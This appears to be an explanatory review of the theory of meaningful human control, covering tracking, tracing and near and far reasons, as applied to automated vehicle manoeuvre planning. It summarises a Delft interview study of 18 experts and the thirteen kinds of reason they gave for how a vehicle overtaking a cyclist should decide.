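# Meaningful human control in automated vehicle manoeuvre planning: the considerations experts identify

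## What meaningful human control asks of a vehicle that plans its own manoeuvres

An automated vehicle, whose software handles some or all of the steering, braking and choice of manoeuvres, catches up with a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road with a solid centre line. To pass with a safe gap, it would have to cross the line, which the traffic rules forbid. If it stays behind, the occupant and the drivers further back lose time, and the cyclist has a car close behind.

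Meaningful human control is a philosophical theory of what it takes for people to stay in control of a machine that acts without their direct input. It requires that the machine's behaviour follow the relevant human reasons and that some suitable person be answerable for what the machine does. The theory does not include a list of reasons for overtaking, merging or giving way. Suryana (2026) compiled one from interviews with 18 experts in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, doctoral work at Delft University of Technology.

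### Between the route and the steering wheel

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, start from a division of driving into three tasks that John Michon proposed in 1985 and that is well known in traffic psychology. Strategic planning is choosing a destination and route, tactical manoeuvring is dealing with traffic along the way, and operational control is steering and using the pedals. Strategic choices constrain tactical ones, which in turn constrain operational ones. A manoeuvre planner handles the tactical task. It takes the route as given, decides whether to overtake, merge, wait or give way, plans the path and speed for the next few seconds, and passes these to the software that steers and brakes.

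The engineering association SAE International grades vehicles from L0 to L5 by how much of the driving the software does. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes the scale as a gradual handover of control from human to software. At L0 the human has full control. At L1 and L2 the human and software share control; an L2 car can steer and keep its distance by itself, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to step in. L3 is supervised autonomy, in which the car drives and a person takes over on request. At L4 and L5 the system has full operational control, with at most a distant human monitor. An L4 vehicle has this control only in the areas and conditions its makers designed it for, while an L5 vehicle has no such limits.

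A human supervisor is a weak safeguard during a manoeuvre. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, cite driver takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds, and a car can begin and finish an overtake in well under 26 seconds. Most of what people want from the manoeuvre therefore has to be built into the planner beforehand.

In Michon's account, a person who has only typed in a destination still has strategic control, because the car goes where it should. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider this account too loose because the person may understand nothing about how the car gets there. It also treats both people and software as controllers, although only people can bear responsibility for a crash. They turned to a debate about weapons for a stricter notion of control.

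### A principle from the debate on weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics feared, among other things, a responsibility gap, in which a civilian dies and nobody can fairly be held responsible. From 2013, the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 circulated papers arguing for a legal requirement of meaningful human control over every individual attack. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) recounts why advocates included the word "meaningful". They held that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without clearly understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Many states were more receptive to the phrase than to an outright ban, partly because it allowed some autonomy in weapons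 and did not require them to define autonomy.

The idea of meaningful human control also left engineers with very little to build on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to fix this with a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, so responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition and ownership of the process becomes the tracing condition.

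### Tracking and tracing

Tracking requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", in a way that people can demonstrate and verify, however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect. If the facts or the people's reasons had been different, the system's behaviour would have changed to suit them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very reliably, but did it by the snow in the background, so it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. A car would have the same defect if it left cyclists a wide gap only where a painted cycle lane happened to push it outwards, even though its record would look considerate as long as it drove on roads with such lanes.

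The reasons that count must be human, but they need not be the driver's. They can also be those of designers, legislators and policymakers, so a car can be under meaningful human control while it overrides its driver. Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war has that weapon under meaningful human control, and is culpable for that reason.

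As a first suggestion for cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed that the vehicle should always obey all the public authority's traffic rules and sometimes follow some of the unwritten conventions among road users, but not an individual driver's private interpretation of them. Road design can also help, since a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still meet the standard if separate lanes ensure that it never encounters one. The suggestion causes a problem on shared roads because, read strictly, it keeps the car behind a bicycle for as long as the solid line lasts.

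Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately direct moral reactions such as blame at them because of those effects and their own role.

Tracking and tracing can each hold without the other. Suppose an L2 car slows by day for everyone who steps onto a pedestrian crossing, and would not have slowed had the crossing been empty. It tracks the relevant reason, which is that pedestrians should not be harmed. Suppose also that the manufacturer knows the cameras weaken at dusk but has shifted all responsibility to the driver through the terms and conditions, while the driver accepts that responsibility and believes the cameras work at any hour. Tracing then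 fails, even at noon when the car responds correctly, because neither party both knows about the weakness and accepts responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe this split between carmakers and drivers as a cause of accidents. Suppose instead that an engineer knows the car overlooks people who cross away from the markings, wishes it did not, and accepts that others will hold her to account. Tracing holds, but tracking fails because the car does not respond to those pedestrians.

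The answerable person does not have to be in the car. *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper for practitioners by Calvert, Johnsen and George, describes a hypothetical vehicle that is blocked by double-parked cars and whose safety settings stop it from crossing a solid line. A traffic management centre can then permit it to cross in that one situation.

### Near reasons and far reasons

To design for tracking, an engineer needs a way to tell reasons apart. When a driver's car steers right, she may want to leave the motorway, get home, be in bed early and do well at work, and each of these reasons explains the movement. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place such reasons on a scale according to how closely they influence the system's behaviour. Proximal reasons are simple and close in time to the behaviour, like the intention to steer right. Distal reasons are more complex and take effect through proximal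 ones, as the plan to go home takes effect turn by turn. A society's norms and values are further along the scale than any driver's plans, and they reach the car through laws and regulations. Only the order of reasons matters, not the absolute delay, so a Mars rover that responds some 14 minutes late to an operator who wants to avoid a crater is still responding to a proximal reason.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to cars such as the Tesla Model S that crashed fatally in 2016. It was running on Autopilot, an L2 system, when its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, so it was responsive to his near reasons. But it could not respond to his wish to arrive safely. It detected neither the lorry nor his inability to intervene, which would have been the cue to slow down and stop in the emergency lane. Tracing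 was also doubtful, since the driver may not have been properly trained for this kind of supervision and the name "Autopilot" may have misled him about his role. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always bring more meaningful human control, and that better automation can increase that control if it makes the car more responsive to the relevant reasons. This conclusion runs against the intuition that control means hands on the wheel, and it is the theory's main attraction for planner designers.

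However, a reason's distance does not determine its weight. They give the example of a rule by which the car follows the nearest reason that does not conflict with a farther one. That rule puts law and safety above the driver's wishes, but they make clear that another policy could favour the driver.

The scale is continuous, and its inventors consider dividing it optional. To sort what experts say, Suryana divides it into Michon's three layers and a fourth, normative layer beyond them. The overtaking manoeuvre illustrates each layer below.

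| Layer | What belongs there | Behind the slow cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | Moral values, legal rules, social expectations | The cyclist should come to no harm; vehicles should keep to their side of a solid line |
| Strategic | High-level goals and longer plans | The occupant wants to reach an appointment on time |
| Tactical | Short-term manoeuvring as circumstances change | The oncoming lane is free now, and a bend is coming up |
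| Operational | Physical actions from moment to moment | Steering out early and gently keeps the gap wide and spares the occupant a jolt |

The planner works at the tactical level, but the manoeuvre it chooses must reflect reasons from all four layers. Sorting these reasons into layers does not determine what the vehicle should do, because some of them conflict within the normative layer. To pass the cyclist safely, the vehicle must leave a wide gap, which means putting a wheel over the line, and the law forbids that. Waiting keeps the cyclist safe and obeys the law, but it becomes worse for the occupant with every minute.

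### Justifying reasons and motives

The word "reason" can mean a motive, which moves a person to act, or a justifying reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of an act whether or not anybody has noticed it. An impatient driver who squeezes past the cyclist has a motive for doing so, but a van approaching from behind the bend is a reason not to pass, even though the driver cannot see it. Motives can rest on a mistake or on bad temper, and a planner that tracked them would reproduce those faults. Suryana makes a related criticism of software that learns to drive by imitation, which can copy human errors because it reproduces what people do and not their reasons for doing it.

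The theory's origins suggest that control depends on justifying reasons. One of the cases behind it concerns a man with agoraphobia who does not go out into the street to help someone, although he could do so without serious risk and knows that he should. He acts on a motive, his fear, but he lacks control because he cannot act on the good reason to help.

Suryana therefore defines reasons, for the interview study, as considerations that justify an action. The experts had to explain what a vehicle should take into account and why, which is a question about justification. Watching people drive would be a better way to learn what actually motivates them in traffic. The study is not quite consistent, since it still uses "motivations or intentions" to define the strategic, tactical and operational layers. Experts can also be wrong about what justifies an action, so the interviews provide informed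 opinion about justifying reasons but don't prove that those reasons hold. Philosophers usually call justifying reasons "normative reasons", which can be confusing here because a justifying reason can belong to any of the four layers, including the operational one.

### Ordinary traffic and crash dilemmas

Much of the ethics of automated vehicles has dealt with trolley cases, named after a thought experiment about a runaway tram, in which a crash is unavoidable and the only choice is whom to harm. In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) cautions against making these cases central. Given the limits of the technology, their assumptions are in tension with one another, and they raise only a limited range of ethical issues. They also seem to demand a moral answer where people who disagree need a political one, and they may be a poor guide to moral knowledge.

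Himmelreich instead considers mundane situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility or turning left across oncoming traffic. Slowing down protects any pedestrian who might be there, but it holds up everyone behind. Human drivers make this decision each time, whereas a manufacturer makes it once for a whole fleet. Himmelreich argued in an article for general readers that a city or society has to agree on the answers to such questions because they concern everyone in it.

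Suryana chose routine situations for similar reasons, and also because existing guidance offers little help with them. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has published models of a "competent and careful" driver as a benchmark for automated vehicles, but these cover events such as another car cutting in, where avoiding a collision benefits everybody. No action is best for everybody when the vehicle is behind the cyclist.

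Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments for setting trolley cases aside, including that they are not going to happen and that they pose the wrong question. (Suryana mistakenly lists Keeling among the critics of trolley cases.) Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that philosophers still disagree about how useful it is to compare automated vehicle accidents with trolley cases.

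This dispute matters less for manoeuvre planning than one might expect. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that automated vehicles also distribute risk between road users in regular traffic, explicitly or implicitly, and that simply braking does not remove the ethical question. Overtaking a cyclist raises the same question of who should bear the danger, though with smaller probabilities. Every ten centimetres of extra room for the cyclist puts the car ten centimetres further into the oncoming lane.

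## How the experts were questioned and their answers sorted

Suryana (2023), in *Expert Perspectives into Automated Vehicle Motion Planning Aligned with Human Reasons*, planned a questionnaire asking people who study and build automated vehicles which reasons a manoeuvre planner should track. It had three aims: to identify the people and reasons that matter in a traffic situation, to assess how those reasons influence the planner's decisions when they conflict, and to measure how far a vehicle's path reflects them. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, report the answers of 18 experts.

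### Who took part

The team invited 35 people: 14 in the United States, 13 in the Netherlands, four in the United Kingdom and one each in Italy, Belgium, Israel and Japan. Eighteen (51%) agreed. Suryana and colleagues write that these 18 came from seven countries, but their table of participants lists only four, with seven people in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. The figure of seven probably comes from the invitations, which went to seven countries. A preprint of the same study, *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), also mentions experts from Germany, Japan and China, but its table includes none of them. In the journal article, which leaves those countries out, Suryana and colleagues ask readers to treat the findings as Western views.

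Twelve of the experts were academics and six worked in industry. The academics' fields included the ethics of AI, human factors (the study of how people work with technical systems), travel behaviour, safety validation and law. The industry experts were two consultants on vehicle safety, a consultant on driving strategy, a software quality engineer, a traffic psychologist and a human factors researcher. The 18 reported an average of more than five years of direct involvement in developing automated vehicles. Only one specialised in motion planning algorithms and only one in law.

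No regulators, insurers or urban planners were interviewed, and nobody was interviewed as a cyclist or passenger. Where the results attribute a reason to a cyclist or a policymaker, an expert was speaking on that person's behalf. Suryana acknowledges this in the dissertation and suggests supplementing the interviews with discrete choice modelling, in which researchers infer the public's priorities from the options people choose.

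The team recruited the first participants from its professional networks, after checking their publications and affiliations, and some of them then suggested others. Researchers often recruit specialists this way because no register of them exists to draw a random sample from. But a group in Delft that works on meaningful human control probably knows many people who already think about vehicles in terms of values and reasons, and people tend to refer others who think like them. This weakens any count of experts more than it weakens the list of reasons. A good reason for leaving a cyclist more room is good however the team found the expert who gave it, but the number of experts who gave it is weak evidence of how common the view is in the profession.

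### The interview

Each interview followed the same 21 questions, which the team had tried out on five doctoral researchers. The experts answered a question about their job and then three open questions. The first was "What should automated vehicles (AVs) consider when planning a manoeuvre?", and the interviewer asked for one example in as much detail as possible. The other two were about the moral aspects a vehicle should consider and how these might affect the manoeuvre plan.

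The experts then watched a video of an automated vehicle behind a slow cyclist, predicted what the people and vehicles in it would do, and explained why. Next they ranked the intentions of the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker by importance, and then ranked three possible manoeuvres by preference. Towards the end they scored, from 0 to 100, how much a vehicle took each of the three parties into account at seven moments of an overtake. The interview closed with two general questions about how a vehicle could recognise people's intentions and handle conflicts between them. The journal article analyses the three open questions, the video case and the ranking of the three parties.

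The interviews took place online. The interviewer shared the questionnaire on screen, read each question aloud and did not comment on the answers, except to clarify something when an expert asked. This kept the interviews comparable and made it hard for the interviewer to steer anyone, but it also meant that the interviewer did not follow up on half-explained answers. None of the three open questions contains the word "why". Most experts justified their examples anyway, but the team had to work out some of the reasons afterwards.

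The wording of the questions also favours moral reasons, because one open question explicitly asks for moral aspects and none asks for strategic, tactical or operational ones. A count of how often experts raised each layer of reasons would therefore partly reflect the questionnaire.

The invitation may also have influenced the answers. The email described the study as being about trade-offs in motion planning for overtaking, and added that people from ethics, design, policy and engineering were welcome too. The experts had therefore read about overtaking and trade-offs before they heard the first open question, which mentions neither. Overtaking may have come to mind more easily as an example, but the experts also discussed lanes reserved for automated vehicles, drivers who run red lights and warnings before a driver has to take over. The word "trade-offs" may matter more, since it implies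 that a good answer weighs several interests against each other. An expert who thinks that the vehicle should simply obey the law may have felt less inclined to say only that, or to take part at all. Without a comparison group that received a neutral invitation, it is impossible to tell whether the wording made the experts more willing to balance interests.

### Coding one answer

Suryana and colleagues used directed content analysis, in which researchers take their main categories from an existing theory and sort what people said into them. The categories here were the four layers of reasons.

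An answer from a safety consultant in the United States, whom Suryana and colleagues list as expert 17, can serve as an example. The consultant recommended that automated vehicles disturb the traffic as little as possible and reduce emissions, because smoother movement avoids inefficient stopping and saves fuel. The team cut each transcript into short units and looked for four components in each:

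1. The consideration is what the vehicle should do. In this case, it should keep traffic moving smoothly.
2. The reason is what justifies that behaviour. Steady traffic burns less fuel and so does less harm to the environment.
3. The human agent is the person or group whose reason it is. The published results name the general public, which expects environmentally responsible driving, and the designers who have to plan for it.
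4. The layer is the reason's place on the scale from distant to immediate. The results list this answer as normative, because sustainability is a public value, and also as strategic, because avoiding stop-and-go traffic takes planning ahead.

Coders could assign more than one layer to a justification with more than one aspect, such as this one. A consideration can also have several reasons. The same consultant added that unstable traffic makes unsafe encounters more likely, so safety is another reason for driving smoothly.

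The example also shows that the last step needs a lot of judgement. The consultant wants smooth traffic to save fuel and cut emissions, and presumably wants lower emissions for the sake of the people exposed to them. A coder could classify this answer as a planning goal or, by following the chain of reasons further, as a moral value.

When an expert gave no reason, Suryana and colleagues inferred one from the rest of the answer. For example, if an expert says only that the vehicle should slow down near pedestrians, the team might infer that the reason is to protect them. That inference would usually be right, but the expert may have been thinking of the speed limit or of not frightening anyone, and those reasons belong to other categories. The team does not mark which reasons it inferred, so readers cannot exclude them.

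Finally, the team grouped units on similar topics, which produced thirteen categories of reasons.

### How far the coders agreed

According to the journal article, one author first listed the reasons found in the transcripts. Two authors then independently decided which of the four layers applied to each item. The team compared their decisions using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The right-hand column below converts the values into percentages for a hypothetical case in which the coders would agree on half the items by chance.

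| Layer | Cohen's kappa | Agreement if chance gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Normative (moral) | 0.77 | about 89% |
| Tactical | 0.62 | 81% |
| Strategic | 0.11 to 0.22 | about 56% to 61% |
| Operational | 0.00 to 0.18 | 50% to 59% |

The two high values each come from a single pair of coders, and Suryana and colleagues offer them as examples, so other pairs may have agreed less. The lowest values may understate agreement, because a few disagreements over a rare label can lower kappa sharply. If two coders each call three items out of 100 operational and pick different ones, they agree on 94 items but still score about zero. Operational entries are scarce in the published results, which may explain part of their low figure. Strategic entries are more common, so rarity explains their low figure less well.

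The coders then discussed their differences until they agreed on a label for every item. They attributed most of the differences to ambiguous phrasing in the experts' answers and to overlapping themes, which meant a reason could plausibly count as both moral and strategic. This is believable, because a continuous scale may have no sharp line between a strategic reason and its neighbours. The coders' eventual agreement does not show that another team would choose the same labels.

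Readers can therefore rely on the layers only in part. The normative and tactical labels have some support, while the strategic and operational ones are closer to a proposal by the Delft team. The layers could also be confused with a second scale, for which Suryana and colleagues use the same four words but which sorts what the vehicle should do instead of why. Their large table of results follows this second scale, including its entries for expert 17. The two scales can classify the same manoeuvre differently. For example, overtaking is a tactical action even when the reason for it, arriving on time, is strategic.

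The list of reasons is more reliable than the assignment of those reasons to layers, because an expert who wanted the vehicle to give clear warning before handing over control still wanted that, whichever layer the coders chose. But the kappa values do not prove that the list is sound. The coders all worked from a list that one author had already drawn up, and no reported figure measures whether a second reader would have found the same reasons in the transcripts or sorted them into the same thirteen groups. In the preprint, Suryana and colleagues described a stricter procedure, in which each coder went through the transcripts separately, but they gave no kappa values. The list also depends partly on the layers, because the team formed its finer categories within each layer. Three of the thirteen categories appear only at the operational level, where the coders agreed least, and these might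 have been placed in a broader category such as safety if the coders had assigned layers differently.

The coding also weakens one of the study's theoretical claims. Suryana and colleagues found that normative reasons mostly involved distant agents such as policymakers and the general public, while reasons in the other layers more often involved occupants and designers. They count this as evidence for the theory's scale of near and far reasons. But the coders considered the human agent when choosing a layer, which would itself produce some of that pattern.

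### Were eighteen interviews enough?

Interview researchers often aim for saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes. In this study, the number of interviews depended on the availability of experts. Suryana and colleagues point out that 9 to 19 participants were often sufficient in similar studies of automated vehicles. They also checked when each category first appeared in their own interviews. All thirteen had appeared by the 14th interview, and the last four interviews added no new ones.

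This is mild evidence that a few more interviews with similar people, using the same questions, would have changed little. It is weaker evidence than a stopping rule fixed in advance would have provided, because the team drew up the categories after collecting all the answers, and new remarks fit easily into broad categories. If one of the last four experts had said something unusual about politeness, for instance, it would have gone into an existing category and the count would have stayed at thirteen. The check also cannot show whether people the team did not approach, such as regulators or experts from countries with very different traffic, would have raised other considerations. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the list is not exhaustive.

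Five of the thirteen categories of reasons each rest on a single expert's answer to the open questions, which is another cause for caution. Two of those five, on constant monitoring of the road and on not relying on an alert driver, came from the same traffic psychologist. If that psychologist had not taken part, the open questions would probably have yielded eleven categories.

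## The thirteen kinds of reason experts gave

Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025) write in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* that earlier work on automated driving prioritised safety, efficiency, comfort and energy consumption. The experts in the Delft interviews raised all four. Suryana and colleagues sorted the experts' other answers into nine more kinds of reason, five of which mainly concern how the vehicle behaves towards people outside it.

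The table below condenses the published results. The letters N, S, T and O (normative, strategic, tactical and operational) mark the level of the behaviour, not of the reason behind it. The last column shows how many different experts gave each reason. The team codes a supervising driver as an occupant, and "operator" in the last two rows refers to that person.

| Reason | What the vehicle should do | Whose reason it is | Layers | Experts |
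|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | Obey traffic law, drive like a predictable "good driver", record red-light running by others | Lawmakers, road users, designers | N, T, O | 6 |
| Social appropriateness | Keep rules visibly, drive courteously, avoid seeming threatening | Road users, general public, local community | N, T | 5 |
| Environmental impact | Keep traffic smooth, cut emissions | General public, designers | N, S | 1 |
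| Fairness | Shield the vulnerable, protect everyone equally, exclude nobody, stay safe when users lapse | General public, road users, vulnerable road users, designers | N, S, T | 6 |
| Efficiency | Make good time, avoid needless hesitation | Occupants, road users, designers | S, T | 3 |
| Acceptance | Drive so that passengers feel safe and comfortable over time | Occupants | S, T | 1 |
| Cultural adaptation | Fit local customs without copying unsafe ones | Lawmakers, local community, road users, designers | N, S, T | 2 |
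| Safety | Limit speed, leave buffers, avoid needless manoeuvres, spot hazards early | General public, road users, vulnerable road users, designers | N, S, T, O | 8 |
| Interaction management | Read other people's intentions and make its own clear | Road users, vulnerable road users, occupants, general public, designers | N, S, T | 9 |
| Comfort | Brake and merge smoothly | Occupants, road users, designers | S, T | 4 |
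| Continuous control | Monitor the surroundings without a break | Designers | O | 1 |
| Vigilance and readiness | Avoid depending on an alert driver, keep the driver engaged | Operators, designers | O | 1 |
| Control transition | Warn clearly and in time before handing over | Operators, designers | O | 1 |

The third column needs to be read with care because Suryana and colleagues describe the people in it as "associated with" a behaviour in one place and as affected by it in another. Designers appear beside eleven of the thirteen reasons, usually because they have to build the behaviour in. For instance, the driver wants a clear warning before a handover, and the designer has to provide it.

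### Keeping the law and being seen to keep it

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count obeying a traffic light as a response to human reasons, because infrastructure and traffic norms reflect the intentions of the designers, policymakers and societies behind them. Six experts gave reasons of this kind. The legal researcher argued that a vehicle that keeps strictly to the law faces fewer unclear choices, because the rules are a widely accepted basis for deciding. A British human factors researcher similarly argued that the rules remain a stable reference where moral guidance is unclear. Both arguments rest on certainty, so they support following even a mediocre rule, which an argument based on safety might not.

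One of the six answers fits the heading badly. A US consultant on driving strategy suggested that when somebody runs a red light, the vehicle should warn others nearby and record the violation so that responsibility is clear afterwards. The vehicle would then be helping to enforce the law against other people, and a society could well want cars to obey the law without wanting them to do that.

Stopping at a red light can also have a social justification. An AI ethicist in the Netherlands said that stopping when there is no immediate hazard shows respect for what society expects. Suryana and colleagues place this under social appropriateness, which concerns how other road users judge the vehicle during an encounter. It differs from rule compliance. At an empty junction at night, the law still requires the car to stop, but no other road user is there to see this as a sign of respect. A car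 can also pass a pedestrian at a legal speed and distance and still frighten them. The same human factors researcher wanted vehicles to avoid movements that feel threatening, and a British researcher who models human behaviour asked for politeness, meaning driving that others experience as considerate.

It is not always clear how much such remarks concern appearances. In the journal article, a Dutch researcher in human-AI interaction wants vehicles to take into account how other people interpret legality, because following rules affects whether behaviour looks safe or fair. In the preprint, Suryana and colleagues present what seems to be the same remark as a point about risk. Human drivers interpret the rules differently and sometimes break them, and a vehicle that accounts for this can respond more safely. On that reading, the remark belongs at least as much under safety.

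Cultural adaptation covers expectations that vary from place to place, such as who yields to whom at a crossing. Two experts raised it. A social scientist wanted the vehicle to adjust to local conventions, while a US safety consultant wanted it to keep to the law where local drivers do not. This category is hard to separate from social appropriateness. The preprint uses the social scientist's comparison of cyclists in the Netherlands and the United States to illustrate social appropriateness, which it calls "social legitimacy", while the article uses it to illustrate cultural adaptation.

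Dong and colleagues use a single broader concept, socially compliant driving. They define it as behaving predictably and meeting the social expectations of other road users, and they include local driving cultures and both formal and informal rules. The concept covers rule compliance, social appropriateness, cultural adaptation and much of interaction management. Keeping these categories separate is more useful to a designer when they conflict, as they do wherever local drivers habitually ignore a rule.

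### Four claims about fairness

Six experts spoke about fairness, but they made at least four different claims, and a planner would have to treat each of them differently.

The researcher in human-AI interaction wanted the vehicle to take more care around people at higher physical risk, such as pedestrians and cyclists. A British safety consultant said the vehicle should also avoid harming animals. Tracking covers only human reasons, so an animal's welfare counts only through people who care about it. Suryana and colleagues therefore attribute this concern to the general public and other road users.

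Two experts asked for equal protection. A researcher in Israel who studies public perception said that the vehicle should treat pedestrians and occupants equally, whatever their wealth or identity. The legal researcher said that safety standards should not vary with a user's social and economic position. In the preprint, Suryana and colleagues give a more concrete version of this point, which is that manufacturers should not reserve safety-critical features for people who can afford premium systems.

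Extra care for some people is compatible with equal protection for all if equality means that the same amount of harm counts the same whoever suffers it. Suppose that moving half a metre further out while overtaking lowers the cyclist's expected harm by six units and raises the occupant's by one. Equal weights favour moving out, because the cyclist has no vehicle body for protection and faces greater harm. But if moving out lowers the cyclist's expected harm by one unit and raises the occupant's by two, equal weights favour staying put, and only a rule that gives vulnerable people additional weight favours moving. The published remarks do not show whether the experts had equal or additional weight in mind.

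A Dutch researcher on road users and infrastructure objected to lanes reserved for automated vehicles, because they could shut out people who cannot afford one. A manoeuvre planner cannot prevent this, because someone else has already decided who may use the lane by the time it plans a path. Suryana's team names designers as the people concerned, but a road authority would normally make that decision. The team also limits its study to manoeuvres and excludes infrastructure, so strictly speaking the objection falls outside its scope.

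The remaining claim comes from a British researcher on user experience, who said that the vehicle should not blame or penalise users whose attention lapses, and that designers should provide a fallback that keeps everyone safe when people make mistakes. This claim concerns who carries responsibility, so it bears on tracing as well as tracking. The traffic psychologist's remark about vigilance supports a similar fallback, but on the grounds that it is unsafe to expect constant attention. Even if relying on the driver's attention were safe enough, the researcher's fairness claim would still count against blaming a driver whose attention lapsed.

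Of these four claims, only extra care for the vulnerable directly changes the vehicle's path from moment to moment. Equal protection mainly limits what information the software may use and how the manufacturer sells it. A planner should not give someone a wider gap because they look rich, and a cheap model should have the same safety functions as an expensive one. The claims about lanes and blame concern decisions people make long before the manoeuvre. A single fairness score for each candidate path could therefore capture only a small part of what the experts meant by fairness.

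### Time, comfort and acceptance

In arguing for efficiency, the researcher in human-AI interaction pointed out, according to the preprint, that putting zero risk first could mean no movement at all. The AI ethicist wanted the vehicle to consider what the passenger is trying to do, such as getting home sooner. The consultant on driving strategy was concerned about other people, because needless stops and hesitation disrupt traffic and frustrate nearby drivers. A planner that treated efficiency only as the passenger's wish would ignore these effects on others.

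Environmental impact, which also affects people away from the road, is included only because of the US safety consultant's answer about fuel and emissions. Smooth traffic often helps both efficiency and the environment, since stop-and-go traffic wastes time and fuel. The two conflict on a fast road, where driving faster saves time but usually uses more energy.

Comfort concerns how the vehicle's movements feel to the people inside. The researcher on user experience mentioned avoiding harsh braking. The researcher on road users and infrastructure linked comfort to safety, because passengers who feel uneasy may override the system, and a confused intervention can create a new danger. This argument depends on the passenger being able to intervene, so it would mostly not apply to an L5 vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals.

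Acceptance is people's willingness to trust and adopt automated vehicles. Suryana and colleagues concede that it may overlap with social appropriateness in practice, but the two differ in who judges and over what period. Passengers and society decide over months or years whether to accept the technology, while a cyclist judges within seconds whether a car is behaving properly. Passengers could accept a car that always gets them to work quickly and smoothly, even if cyclists along the route feel bullied by it. In the longer run, the cyclists' experience may also affect acceptance, because they are part of the society that decides whether to trust the technology.

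The article attributes acceptance to expert 6, the AI ethicist, in its text, but to expert 5, the researcher on road users and infrastructure, in its table. Suryana repeats the mismatch in the dissertation. In the preprint, Suryana and colleagues name expert 5 in both places, and the remark they report there includes the same worry about uneasy passengers who intervene, so naming expert 6 was probably a mistake. If the remark was expert 5's, one person's line of thought appears under both comfort and acceptance, and nobody else gave acceptance as a reason in answer to the open questions.

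### Safety and being understood

Eight experts gave reasons that Suryana and colleagues classify as safety, meaning that the vehicle should anticipate threats and limit the chance of harm. A US software quality engineer said that every unnecessary manoeuvre can add risk, so the vehicle should make fewer manoeuvres when it can progress safely without them. The engineer also wanted a vehicle whose sensors become unreliable to assess the whole situation before responding.

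Two experts who both put safety first could still want different manoeuvres, because they may have different people's safety in mind. The consultant on driving strategy said that in uncertain situations the vehicle should give priority to protecting its occupants. This remark is in the article's text, but its table doesn't list occupants among the people connected with safety. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that can minimise risk from the perspective of any road user. The risk to other road users generally differed from the risk to the vehicle, and lowering the vehicle's risk could raise theirs. The planner reduced overall traffic risk most when it balanced everybody's risks, which put the vehicle at slightly higher risk.

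Nine experts cited interaction management, more than any other kind of reason. It involves working out what other people are about to do and making the vehicle's own intentions clear to them. A US researcher on safety validation said the vehicle should detect the road users around it, infer whether they are slowing, crossing or changing direction, and signal its own manoeuvre so that they can anticipate it. Other experts applied the idea to merging, unmarked crossings and hazard signals.

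Suryana and colleagues distinguish comfort, which concerns people inside the vehicle, from interaction management, which concerns people outside who have to interpret what it does. Braking can affect both. Slowing early and gently is barely noticeable to the passenger but may leave a pedestrian unsure whether the car is stopping for them, while braking more firmly is clearer to the pedestrian but jolts the passenger. The categories overlap. The British safety consultant wanted driving that is comfortable for passengers and intuitive to people nearby, and the team placed this answer under comfort.

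Continuous control, vigilance and readiness, and control transition deal with watching the road and sharing the driving between vehicle and driver. Their names describe what the vehicle should do, which the study calls a consideration rather than a reason. The reason for monitoring the road continuously is that the vehicle can then react in time to keep people safe. Safety also underlies several other categories. The researcher on safety validation wanted the vehicle to read people's intentions so that it could avoid unsafe encounters, and the argument about overrides treats comfort as a means to safety. An engineer who scored all thirteen reasons separately and added up the results would risk counting safety several times.

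### How many experts stand behind each reason

The published table contains 48 pairings of an expert with a reason. Safety and interaction management account for 17 of them, and 14 of the 18 experts gave at least one of these two reasons. Five of the thirteen reasons came from only one expert each.

Experts who did not mention a reason may still have agreed with it. The opening question asked for one example, so someone who chose to talk about merging had no particular need to mention emissions. The counts also depend on how the team categorised each answer. According to the preprint, expert 5 described safety as non-negotiable in the answer on acceptance, but is not among the eight experts listed under safety. The researcher in human-AI interaction contributed to five categories, while two other experts appear in only one each.

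High counts can also be misleading. Interaction management is a broad category that covers predicting what pedestrians will do, signalling, cooperating while merging, and slowing down to communicate. Control transition covers only the warning before a handover, so fewer experts were likely to mention it. No more than three experts made any single recommendation within interaction management. The most widely shared entry in the table, given by four experts, is to follow traffic rules as a social duty and moral baseline, although the experts disagree about when a vehicle may break a rule.

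### One reason on several layers

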